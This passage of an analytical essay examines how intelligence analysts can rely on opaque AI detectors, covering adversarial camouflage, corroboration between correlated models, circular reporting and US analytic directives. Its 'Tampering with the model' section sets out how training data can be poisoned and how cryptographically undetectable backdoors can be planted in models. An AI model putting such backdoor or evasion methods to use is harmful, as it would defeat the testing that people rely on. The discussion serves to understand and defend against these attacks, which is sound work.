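Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, did this with three real cars, filmed from about 40 metres up at one site and from a drone at about 60 metres at another. The detector's average score fell to between 20% and 75% of its level without the patterns. A car that normally scored 0.95 would score between 0.19 and 0.71, which is below the launcher model's threshold of 0.8. However, Woo and Lee designed the patterns with full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. Their 7,351 video frames also show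 only three cars, so the results may not hold for others. The placement that worked best in simulation did worse outdoors.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put printed patterns on two die-cast model vehicles. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the range of heights they had simulated, the pattern never made the detector lose the vehicle. With so few pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, above the 12.1% their simulations had predicted, so the experiment can't show whether the simulations were right. They warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

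They also found that much of the apparent success in simulation had little to do with the design, because a plain decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine tenths of the detectors' failures. Similarly, in simulations by Woo and Lee, a random pattern on the roof reduced a standard measure of detection accuracy from 56% to 20%, and the designed pattern reduced it to 6%. Anyone who reports that a pattern fooled a detector should therefore say how often an ordinary tarpaulin would have done so.

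An army trying to deceive a detector also can't know exactly what image a satellite will take. Shrestha and colleagues tested patterns against a model that outlines vehicles. When they fitted a pattern to a single image, the model lost 47% of the vehicle area that the pattern didn't cover. When one pattern had to work for every vehicle and viewpoint, the model lost 6.5% of that area. The lower figure is therefore the more realistic one.

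*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports the most dramatic result, in which camouflage suppressed every detection. The test used a projector and 3D-printed models 18 centimetres long, and included too few images to calculate the usual accuracy measure. Some of the vehicles may have scored as high as 0.55, so the detector might have found them at a lower threshold, but with more false alarms.

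These experiments probably apply more to drone images than to satellite images. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, each pixel covered about 6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre panel was about 36 pixels wide. In the sharpest commercial satellite images, where a pixel covers about 30 centimetres, the same panel would be only seven pixels wide, and most of the pattern would blur away. Netting and full-size decoys don't depend on fine detail.

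There is also little evidence about real military camouflage. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) assembled test pictures of 15 types of military vehicle but found camouflaged examples of only seven. It had 69 images, covering four types, of camouflage designed to work in several parts of the spectrum. Most of its camouflaged pictures are close-ups from the ground, so they can't show how a detector would perform from above.

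### Tampering with the model

An adversary who can influence a model's training doesn't need to disguise his launchers. He might add mislabelled or altered images to a collection that engineers will use. Ordinary tests will show if this makes the model worse in general, but if it only makes the model miss one type of truck, testers will notice only if they have correctly labelled pictures of that truck. When the test images come from the same corrupted collection, the test may even count the wrong labels as correct answers.

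The adversary could corrupt some of the training data without touching a computer, by leaving decoys that image labellers will mistake for launchers. *AutoDetect* (2025) proposes a way to detect attacks on the training data of military object detectors. The method would probably be less useful against such decoys, because the images are genuine and the labellers believe their labels are correct.

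A hidden trigger, or backdoor, leaves the model's accuracy almost unchanged. The model behaves normally unless an input contains a feature the attacker knows about, and then it gives the answer he wants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under certain assumptions, no practical test can find some of these triggers.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" considers a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. One method in the paper works for any model and relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company builds the verification into the model. If tiny details of an input form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company has chosen, and otherwise it gives its usual answer. To find even one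 input on which the altered model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no feasible amount of computing can do. Running more ordinary test scenes would therefore not help the tester find the trigger.

That proof applies to testers who can run the model but can't look inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for two simple kinds of network, even an engineer with all the weights and training data can't tell whether there is a trigger. In these cases the company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. This second proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, which experts widely believe but nobody has proved.

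Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor in some deep networks so well that even unlimited computing power would hardly help anyone detect it. The proof requires the network to begin with a fixed layer of random numbers, and the backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. They also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where an outsider without the key can do more with the model than the trainer can with the key. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim that backdoors can be made undetectable in ordinary image classifiers, which they tested on small benchmark images.

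Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit for attackers who can act only through the labels of training data. If a training procedure can learn the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can reconstruct it by running the same procedure. The limit doesn't apply to the 2022 constructions, which don't work through labels. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which an agency that doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have.

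A defender may also be able to remove a trigger without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) do this by running the model on randomly chosen inputs and combining the outputs to work out the one they want. The attacker can't predict the inputs, so he can't corrupt the outputs for most of them. The method requires the correct outputs to follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, and nobody has shown that this is true of launcher detection. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

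In the launcher case, the greatest obstacle to these attacks may be physical. In the 2022 paper's example, a loan applicant changes the last digits of the amount he asks for. An army that repaints a truck doesn't have that kind of control over the last digits of the pixel values in someone else's satellite image. Sunlight, haze and the sensor would alter any delicate mark, and the proofs don't show that a trigger would survive this. The danger is greater if the adversary can edit image files after collection, or if he uses a cruder trigger, though inspectors might find it.

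To plant a hidden trigger in a model, an adversary needs access to its training. An agency can make that harder by training its own models and generating the random numbers itself. A long record of correct detections can't replace these precautions, because it would look the same whether or not the model had a trigger.

### Does it help to understand the flag?

If the analyst knew what had caused a flag, she could ask how easily someone could fake it. In 1970, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished "signals," which a liar can produce as easily as an honest person can, from "indices," which observers trust because they seem too closely tied to the truth to fake. A captain can change his radar's range setting with a switch, so short radar pulses are poor evidence once captains know that navies look for them. The way a ship rides higher in the water after unloading is much harder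 to fake. If the analyst sees only a score of 0.9, she can't tell which kind of evidence she has.

Foster (2026), in *Measurement for Opaque Systems*, uses a similar approach to study al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, whose inner workings outsiders can't observe. She fits simple models that a person can follow separately to the group's statements, records of its attacks and outside coverage of it. The group may lie in its statements, but it can less easily fake where it fights. Without ground truth to score the models against, she checks whether they succeed and fail where a theory of the group predicts. She can do this because she knows what each model measures and who controls the data, whereas the analyst doesn't know these things about the ship's flag.

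People who understood their evidence have still been fooled. GARBO's controllers could read every word he sent them, and they still believed him. Suspecting deception can also mislead analysts, as when they decided that a wall contradicting CURVEBALL's story must be an Iraqi trick. Jervis noted that once observers rely on an index, others have a reason to learn to manipulate it.

An analyst may also share the model's blind spot, since people with her training labelled its examples. If the model flags a good replica and an attribution highlights the long tube on the truck, the explanation correctly shows what the model relied on, but the tube is what the army wanted her to see. The explanation would probably make her more confident without good reason.

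Understanding why a model flagged something helps most when the deception exploits a weakness that people don't have. If a speckled poster made the model flag a bus as a launcher, anyone who opened the image would see a bus. Understanding helps much less against a good replica, and not at all against successful concealment, because then there is no flag to understand.

An agency can also get some of this protection without explaining individual flags. It could pay a team to try to fool the launcher model, with a fixed budget and a month to prepare, and report how often they succeeded. The result would still be a record of accuracy, but on cases chosen to make the model fail. The team might not think of everything the army would, but if they succeeded in a week with plywood and paint, the analyst would know not to rely much on a sensitivity of 95%.

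### Whether AI favours the deceiver

*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) argued that the technologies of misdirection were beating the sensors and software that military planners have long hoped would let them see everything on a battlefield. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, developed the argument in a 2023 book about AI and nuclear war, which describes "fog-of-war machines". According to Karadeniz's (2025) review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, these machines combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. Geist also thinks that basic limits on reasoning under uncertainty put total awareness out of reach.

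Geist's argument matters for nuclear strategy because a country that could find all of an enemy's missiles might be tempted to destroy them in a surprise attack. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with the fear that AI will make such attacks more likely to succeed. If he is right, AI would help countries hide their missiles, and nuclear deterrence would hold.

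The launcher example shows why the hider has an advantage. Suppose an attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each of 100 launchers. He would still expect to miss five, and his chance of finding all of them is about 0.6%. If each of those five carries a nuclear missile, they are probably enough to deter him. The army hiding them doesn't need to fool the detector most of the time, and each decoy that works makes the attacker waste a weapon.

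Most intelligence questions are less demanding. The all-source analyst wants to know whether the missile brigade is leaving its garrison, and correctly identifying a few launchers on the road may be enough. To fool him, the army would have to hide nearly all of its launchers or stage a convincing move with decoys, complete with fuel trucks, radio traffic and soldiers' phone calls. AI could help the army stage the move, but it could also help the agency notice that an apparent launcher has not moved for three weeks.

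The experiments so far don't show which side gains more. The deceptions worked best when their designers knew the detector in detail, and few armies will know another country's classified model that well. Geist's conclusion seems right for an attacker who has to find every launcher, but it is much less certain for an analyst who needs to find only a few.

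## Corroboration and circular reporting

An analyst who can't check a flag can still look for a second source that reports the same thing. The two reports corroborate each other to the extent that their errors are unrelated given the truth.

Suppose the agency has the better launcher model, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.01%, and buys another model with the same figures from a vendor. The models' errors are unrelated if, among empty scenes, a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely, and if, among scenes with launchers, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. The definition treats the two kinds of scene separately because two good models both respond to launchers, so they will agree about most scenes even if their errors are unrelated.

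In the million-scene search, the agency's model flags 95 launchers and 100 empty scenes, so about 49% of its flags are correct. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the vendor's model will also flag about 90 of those 95 launchers and 0.01% of the 100 empty scenes, or a hundredth of a scene on average. A scene that both models flag is then more than 99.9% likely to contain a launcher.

If the vendor's model repeats half of the agency model's false alarms, both models flag 90 launchers and 50 empty scenes, so a scene flagged by both has only a 64% probability of containing a launcher. The vendor's flag then multiplies the odds of a launcher by 1.9 (95% divided by 50%), compared with 9,500 (95% divided by 0.01%) if the models' errors were unrelated.

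| Share of the agency model's false alarms that the vendor's model repeats | Launchers that both flag | Empty scenes that both flag | Chance that a scene both flag contains a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (unrelated errors) | 90 | 0.01 | 99.99% |
| 1% | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 50% | 90 | 50 | 64% |

The vendor's test report could be identical in all four cases, because 100 false alarms in a million scenes are a rate of 0.01% whichever scenes they fall in. The agency has to run both models on the same scenes to measure the overlap. This is practical for launchers, because an analyst can open the agency model's flags, pick out the 100 false alarms, and count how many the vendor's model repeated. If the count is zero, the rule of three puts the overlap below 3%, and a scene that both models flag is at least 97% likely to contain a launcher.

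### What two detectors can share

Two models can be independent in one respect but not in another. If both analyze the same satellite image, a shadow that makes a stack of pipes look like a missile tube may cause both to make the same error. An image taken by another satellite an hour later wouldn't have that shadow, but the models could still share errors if they were trained on the same images. If most launchers in those images stood in forest clearings, for example, both models might mistake other objects in clearings for launchers.

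Companies often start from the same publicly available network and adjust it for their own purposes. Two such models may have the same blind spots even if the companies used different images. Models may also share errors if they learned from the same labels. If one team of labellers mistook a type of crane truck for a launcher, any model trained on their labels may make the same mistake, including a radar model whose developers copied the labels from matching photographs.

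Finally, the analyst may receive the vendor's detection directly and then again from an allied service that buys from the same vendor. The two reports share at least the start of a reporting channel, and both contain the same detection.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before agencies used learned models. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system accepts the majority's answer. The promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

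For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million more.

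Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on about 0.07% of the tests. If the failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests, but they did so on 1,255. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from California failed on all 323 of those tests, although it failed on fewer than one test in a thousand overall.

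The students had found the same things difficult. Four of them compared cosines instead of angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Some overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

Knight and Leveson warned that the result came from one small problem and might not extend to others. They didn't conclude that extra versions were useless. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on all one million tests. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

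Extra versions of a program are now much cheaper because language models can write them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with the idea again. But language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models answering harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

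Models from the same company agreed on more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Accurate models may no longer make the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions that mislead all models. Some of the agreement could also come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark two models wrong when both gave the right answer.

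The October 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found still more agreement. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

These are exam questions, and launcher detectors' errors may overlap less. If they behave similarly, an agency could be making a mistake by buying the two most accurate detectors. A matching detection from a worse model that finds only 80% of launchers, but repeats 1% of the agency model's false alarms, would raise the probability of a launcher from 49% to about 99%. A match from the excellent model, which repeats half of those false alarms, would raise it to 64%.

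### The uranium from Niger

In circular reporting, one human report arrives through several channels, and readers unknowingly count it as several reports. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) documents a well-known case.

On 15 October 2001 the CIA circulated a foreign intelligence service's report that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. The service was widely reported to be Italy's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. Three days later the CIA told senior readers that no other source corroborated the agreement. A second report in February 2002 included what was described as the "verbatim text" of a sales agreement, and a third report followed in March. Both came from the same service,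 which didn't tell the CIA how it had obtained the information.

The additional detail impressed analysts at the CIA and the DIA, although a forger can also supply detail. Analysts at the State Department still doubted the story, partly because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's uranium.

That October an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of documents about the deal. A State Department analyst noticed that a companion paper, which bore the same stamp as the uranium papers, described Iraq and Iran as partners in a military campaign against the major powers. He found this "completely implausible". CIA analysts didn't ask for copies at the time because they thought they already had the text. The documents couldn't corroborate reports that repeated them, but they could have discredited those reports.

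In November a French official told American diplomats that France had information about an attempted purchase and believed it. The following March, the US government learned that the French had based their initial assessment on the same documents.

Suppose an analyst initially gave the story a 10% chance of being true, and thought a report like this was three times as likely if the story was true as if it was false. After one report, the probability should be 25%. If she treated the service's three reports and the French statement as four independent pieces of evidence, she would get 90%.

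The International Atomic Energy Agency examined the documents in early 2003, and its head told the UN Security Council that they were "in fact not authentic" (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). The CIA recalled its three reports in April. In June it told its director that it no longer had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

Some of the reporting in the affair was independent. In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador to Niger, where a former prime minister told him that an Iraqi delegation had visited in 1999 and that he believed it wanted uranium. This was separate evidence of Iraqi interest, but not of a sale. In November 2002 a US Navy report named a West African businessman who was willing to talk about uranium said to be in a warehouse in Benin, but nobody contacted him. An American officer who visited the warehouse in December saw what looked like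 bales of cotton.

Britain's claim that Iraq had sought African uranium, which President Bush repeated in January 2003, may also have had a separate basis. According to extracts from Lord Butler's review in the Los Angeles Times (2004), Britain had credible intelligence from several sources about the purpose of the 1999 visit, and did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment. A French official told the newspaper that his country's experts had seen "no backup" for the claim (*French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence*). Britain's not having the documents is weak evidence that its intelligence was independent of them, because the CIA didn't have them either when it received three reports based on them. Britain's use of several sources is a stronger argument, if those sources were separate.

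In February 2003 the CIA had a report from a foreign intelligence service about a 1999 uranium deal, and rightly asked for confirmation that the information hadn't come from a third country's service. The reply described it as of "national origin". This was useful, but it only ruled out borrowing from another service, and two services can each obtain the same forgery on their own.

### How a detection can confirm itself

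Software can produce the same circularity faster. Suppose the launcher model flags a crane truck and a tired reviewer approves the detection. Engineers add the scene to the training data with the label "launcher", and the next version learns to flag crane trucks with more confidence. If the scene also goes into the test set, the test counts the new version's error as a correct detection. An analyst would then see two versions in agreement and an improved test score, both resulting from one reviewer's mistake.

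An agency might also run software that combines detections with other data to estimate whether a missile brigade is moving. If that software uses the launcher model's detections as input, its report of movement is not further evidence that the launcher is there, even though the report comes from a different system.

Asking a second model to review the flags may not fix the problem. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others, the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models. Knight and Leveson had objected to an earlier version of this practice, in which engineers proposed to run two programs on many test cases and assume the output was correct whenever the programs agreed.

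A flag can also lose its origin as people rewrite it. An analyst turns the vendor's detection into "imagery shows", an ally changes that to "reporting indicates" in a digest, and a language model summarising both may write "multiple sources". Federal News Network reported that US standards now cover how analysts should cite the output of classification models, but a citation helps only if every later writer keeps it.

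The hardest kind of circular reporting to notice begins with a sensible request for more images. Suppose a model flags empty sites, and a satellite then photographs each one ten more times. If each pass has a 10% chance of showing something mildly suspicious, such as a fuel truck, the analyst will see at least one suspicious thing at about 65% of the sites. To know whether that means anything, she needs ten images each of similar sites that the model didn't flag. The tanker trucks in Iraq may have misled analysts in much the same way.

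Following up a flag can change the ship's behaviour. A patrol boat starts to follow it, and the captain changes his radar setting and answers the boat's calls. The model has learned to associate both changes with smuggling, so it gives the ship a higher score.

A follow-up prompted by a machine's flag still corroborates the flag if it could easily have contradicted it. In 1962 the CIA used informants' reports to decide where to send a U-2 over Cuba. The photographs were still independent evidence, because the plane would have photographed something else if the informants had been wrong.

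### Heat and radar

Governments have taken independence most seriously in missile warning, because a shared error could start a nuclear war. The US military requires two different information sources to confirm an incoming missile before it would launch a retaliatory strike, according to the Jamestown Foundation. This rule, called dual phenomenology, relies mainly on infrared satellites and radar. US Strategic Command also uses it to decide how serious a threat is when satellites detect a possible launch, according to a Nautilus Institute essay on the command's instructions.

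The satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. The radars detect radio waves that bounce off the missile once it has risen above their horizon. Sunlight on a cloud can look like exhaust to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't return a radar echo. In 1960, echoes from the rising moon registered as missiles on a new American radar in Greenland, but the moon has no exhaust for an infrared sensor to detect. Two infrared satellites would be better than one, particularly if they viewed the launch from different angles. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* describes a lasting desire for as many vantage points and types of sensor as possible. But a second satellite of the same type could share a weakness that a radar doesn't have, much as a speck near the Vela satellite might have caused a false signal in both of its light sensors.

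Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether this was an attack. He reported a false alarm. Soviet investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

The system had reported five launches, but the same sunlight could have caused all five reports, so they were not independent evidence. Petrov later said that he had expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had shown nothing. The last reason was weak in the first few minutes, because a missile from America would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon and they would have shown nothing either way. Petrov had to judge before a different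 kind of sensor could help him, and he relied on his idea of what an attack would look like.

Reports from different sensors don't corroborate one another if they all pass through one faulty computer. In November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a test had entered the live warning system. The posts were all displaying the same data, so their agreement did not confirm the attack. Officers found the mistake by contacting the satellite and radar stations directly.

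### Does the second source add anything?

An analyst can test whether a second report corroborates an earlier one by comparing how likely she would be to receive it if the earlier one were right with how likely she would be to receive it if the earlier one were wrong. If the two likelihoods are about the same, the second report adds nothing, however good its source is. If the first Niger report was wrong because someone had forged a contract, the same service would probably have sent the third one anyway. By contrast, if sunlight has triggered a false alarm on an infrared satellite, a radar is very unlikely to show a missile.

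To answer the question, she needs some idea of how the earlier report could be wrong. She has one for the launcher because she has opened many false alarms and found crane trucks and sheds. No one can say what the model responded to in the case of the ship, so she can't judge whether the same thing would mislead another model. The model's opacity therefore weakens corroboration as well as the original detection.

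An analyst can still estimate how much a second model adds by counting its results on past cases. Suppose navies boarded 60 ships that the first emissions model had flagged, and 45 were smugglers. Engineers then run a second model on the stored recordings, and it flags 40 of the 45 smugglers and six of the 15 innocent ships. Of the 46 ships that both models flagged, 87% were smugglers, compared with 75% for the first model alone. This figure doesn't assume that the models are independent. But with only 46 ships, the true share could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%, so the second model may have added almost nothing.

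More boardings would narrow the range, but some claims need more testing than anyone can do. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't show that programs fail independently when they must almost never fail, and that the arguments for assuming independence aren't strong enough. An agency assumes independence when it multiplies the error rates of two ship-detection models to claim 99.99% accuracy.

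The clerk in the port would be a better second source. He saw crates, so anything that caused a false detection by the emissions model is unlikely to have misled him. This holds if he reported before the flag or without knowing about it. If his case officer asked whether the ship had moved cargo on Tuesday, the clerk may have said yes because he could tell the officer wanted that answer.

One could object that if only fully independent sources counted, no source could ever corroborate another. All sources observe the same world, the same few analysts interpret what they report, and one adversary may be trying to deceive all of them. For example, a decoy with a warm engine and a metal tube can fool both an infrared sensor and a radar.

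Corroboration doesn't require full independence, which the objection rightly says is unattainable. In the launcher search, a vendor's model that repeats 10% of the false alarms does so a thousand times as often as an independent model would, yet it still raises the probability from 49% to 90%. In her study of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, Foster accepts sources that are only "partially independent", but she rules out her method where there is just one type of data. Her sources may overlap more than they seem to, since databases of attacks often rely on the same journalism that makes up outside coverage of a group.

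The agency can choose a second source that doesn't share the first one's errors. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers work out how components could fail together and change the design, rather than relying on separate teams to produce different faults by chance. If shadows cause most of the launcher model's false alarms, the agency should buy radar images before it buys another model for the same photographs.

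Waiting for a second source also means missing some real targets. If both models must flag a scene, the search finds 90 launchers instead of 95. If concealment halves each model's sensitivity and their misses are unrelated, it finds only about 23 of the 100. The CIA's head of analysis told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that analysts ideally want corroboration from a well-tested source, "but with terrorism you can't dismiss the walk-in", meaning a stranger who turns up with a warning. An uncorroborated flag on a ship may also be the only warning anyone gets, and the analyst can pass it on as long as she doesn't count it twice.

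## Standing behind a finished assessment

An all-source analyst who writes "a model flagged this ship" is reporting what software did. If he writes "this ship probably transferred cargo on Tuesday night", he is making a claim about the ship, and a minister who reads it may ask how he knows. He could cite the navies' boardings, which found smugglers on 45 of 60 flagged ships. That record makes his claim probably true, but it doesn't settle whether he may put it in an assessment as his own judgment.

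People often need more than probability before they may assert something. Suppose a man holds one of a million tickets in a lottery whose result is still unannounced. A friend who tells him "your ticket lost" is almost certainly right, but he could fairly reply that she doesn't know that. In 1996 the philosopher Timothy Williamson used such cases to argue that people should assert only what they know. The friend could avoid the complaint by saying that the ticket almost certainly lost. The analyst can do the same, because intelligence judgments nearly always contain a word like "probably". He has to know only that the ship probably transferred cargo, and the machine's good track record could give him that knowledge.

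### The doctor who could not discuss the diagnosis

In 2011 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey described a case in which even knowing something seems not to be enough to justify asserting it. Matilda, an experienced cancer specialist, orders scans for a patient called Derek. The results arrive on her day off, so Nancy, a competent colleague, reads them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda then gives Derek the diagnosis.

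Lackey accepts that Matilda knows the diagnosis, since it is right and Nancy is reliable, but still thinks Matilda should not have asserted it. Derek will want to know what the scans showed and whether it could be something else. A patient can reasonably expect his specialist to answer, and Matilda can't because she knows only the conclusion.

J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon argued in the same year that Matilda lacks understanding, and that stronger evidence would not give it to her. If they are right, raising Nancy's accuracy from 95% to 99.9% would not help, because Derek's questions would still go unanswered. Similarly, if a minister asks what the ship did that night that looked suspicious, another hundred boardings would not help the analyst answer.

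A defender of second-hand reporting can reply that Matilda's mistake was to speak as if the diagnosis were her own. She could have said that a colleague had read the scans and found cancer, that she had not seen them herself, and that Nancy would come and explain. Derek might be unhappy with this, but he could not accuse her of claiming to know more than she did. Intelligence analysts attribute claims to others in this way every day. A minister who reads "a source with direct access reports" doesn't expect the analyst to have met the source, and a minister who reads "an automated system flagged" has no reason to expect the analyst to understand the system.

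The reply works for the sentence that reports the flag, but a finished assessment also gives the analyst's own judgment, which is partly why ministers read it. He can explain that judgment by discussing his other evidence, if he has any. If the flag is all he has, he can add only arithmetic, and he is in Matilda's position even though he has named his source. Matilda's honest version also ends with a visit from Nancy. The minister could send for the evaluator who tested the model, but the evaluator could discuss only the 60 boardings, not this ship.

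Matilda probably breaks a rule for doctors, and a receptionist who repeated Nancy's words to Derek's wife would probably not be claiming any expertise. That doesn't release the analyst, because he has professional duties too, and his employers have written them down.

### What US analysts must put in writing

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies and issues directives that bind all of them. Its Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the rules for analytic products. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), McMahon, a US government analyst, traces these rules to a law Congress passed in 2004 after the faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons. McMahon notes that the directive doesn't explicitly discuss technology's role in analysis. The directive does not require analysts to explain how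 an instrument works.

A track record fits several clauses well. Following ICD 206, a companion directive on sourcing, products must identify the sources and methodologies behind a judgment and describe what affects their quality. ODNI lists factors such as accuracy, age, validation, possible deception and the technical elements of collection. For the ship, the analyst could report the results of the 60 boardings, the route, the dates and the version of the model. Readers seldom learn that much about a human source. The analyst would also have to say that nobody had tested the model against crews trying to fool it.

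Other clauses support using the flag. Analysis should draw on all relevant information available, and analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An analyst who leaves out a flag with a 75% chance of being right, only because he can't explain it, may be breaking those rules.

The directive also tells analysts to separate underlying information from judgments, which is hard to do in the ship's case. "The radar pulses became shorter at 2:10" is information. "The ship behaved abnormally" is a judgment, but software made it, and the directive mentions only judgments that analysts make. In McMahon's example of a surveillance report, he wants an AI tool to be able to report that a driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, and not just that he drove "evasively", so that the analyst can decide whether the word fits. The ship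 model gives only a judgment like "evasively", without the observations an analyst would need to check it.

Products must also assess plausible alternative explanations. A record can help with this if the inspectors wrote down what they found. Suppose that of the 15 innocent ships they boarded, eight had been steering through fishing fleets, five had new radar sets, and two were never explained. The analyst could then report about a 13% chance that this ship was avoiding fishing boats and an 8% chance that it had a new radar. Without knowing what triggered the flag, he can't say whether either explanation fits this ship better than it fits the average flagged ship. He would also miss any innocent explanation that didn't occur among the 15.

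The requirement to explain changes of judgment is the hardest to meet. When an agency changes a judgment, its product should explain what new information or different reasoning led to the change. Suppose engineers retrain the model in March and the new version does not flag Tuesday's recording. Nobody has learned anything new about the ship. If the new version has the better record, the analyst should probably withdraw his judgment, but he can say only that the software changed. A minister who had already asked a navy to board the ship would find that a poor explanation, and she would be right to wonder what the next version will do.

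Finally, the directive requires coherent reasoning supported by relevant information. "Three quarters of the ships flagged on this route had transferred cargo, and the model flagged this one" is coherent reasoning, and the text does not require the reasoning to concern what this particular ship did. So an assessment that rests on a track record can comply with the letter of ICD 203. It easily meets the clauses on sources but barely meets those on alternatives and changes of judgment, which are the ones that would help a reader with the sort of questions Derek wanted to ask.

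### Who answers for the machine

ODNI's ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers AI directly. Director Avril Haines signed it on 17 January 2025, days before she left office. ODNI later made a technical amendment to reflect executive orders that President Trump signed on 20 January, which repealed an earlier order on diversity.

Under the directive, intelligence personnel remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, so an analyst can't excuse a bad judgment by blaming the model. A record helps him defend that judgment. If the ship turns out to have carried grain, a reviewer can ask whether he knew the model's error rate, checked that it applied to this version and route, and reported it correctly. If he did, he behaved reasonably, like a doctor who prescribes a well-tested drug that fails. The reviewer will also want to know why the flag was wrong.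 It could be an ordinary error from a model that errs a quarter of the time, or the first sign that smugglers have changed their methods. Without an explanation, the agency needs many more boardings to find out which.

Agencies must also tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. NGA's "machine-generated" label is one way to do this. The requirement has a broad exception for when operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent disclosure. A reader who sees no notice therefore can't tell whether people did all the work or the agency is keeping its use of AI secret.

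The clause that seems most likely to require reasons says that personnel must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI finding when appropriate. An imagery analyst does this for the launcher by looking at the image. Anyone can reject a ship flag by deleting it, but rejecting flags without grounds makes the results worse. If analysts had thrown out 15 of the 60 flags at random, about 11 of those ships would have been smugglers.

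Even without an explanation, analysts can find some grounds for challenging a detection. The ship's route may be new, the engineers may have retrained the model last week, or a fishing fleet may have crossed the ship's path. These are reasons to doubt that the model's past record applies, and a good analyst should look for them. But they don't let him challenge the model's interpretation of this recording as he might challenge a colleague's reading of a photograph. The words "when appropriate" let agencies decide how much of a challenge they have to make possible.

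The rest of ICD 505 covers performance in much more detail. Agencies must audit their AI periodically, test it for unexpected shifts, list each model in a registry, and give 30 days' notice of planned changes that could seriously harm another agency's work. That notice might spare the analyst a surprise in March. Agencies can waive minimum risk practices if they report the waiver within three days. The directive doesn't itself require explanations of individual outputs, but it does require agencies to follow separate guidance on AI ethics. Under the directive, AI should also, when relevant, allow personnel to follow ICD 203 and ICD 206, which brings the analyst back to the clauses on alternatives and changes of judgment.

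### Proposals to change the rules

McMahon proposes adding a paragraph to ICD 203 on generative AI tools, which produce new text or images. Analysts who use them would have to rely on independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He also argues that analysts need to understand and explain how a tool got its results, because otherwise they won't trust or use it.

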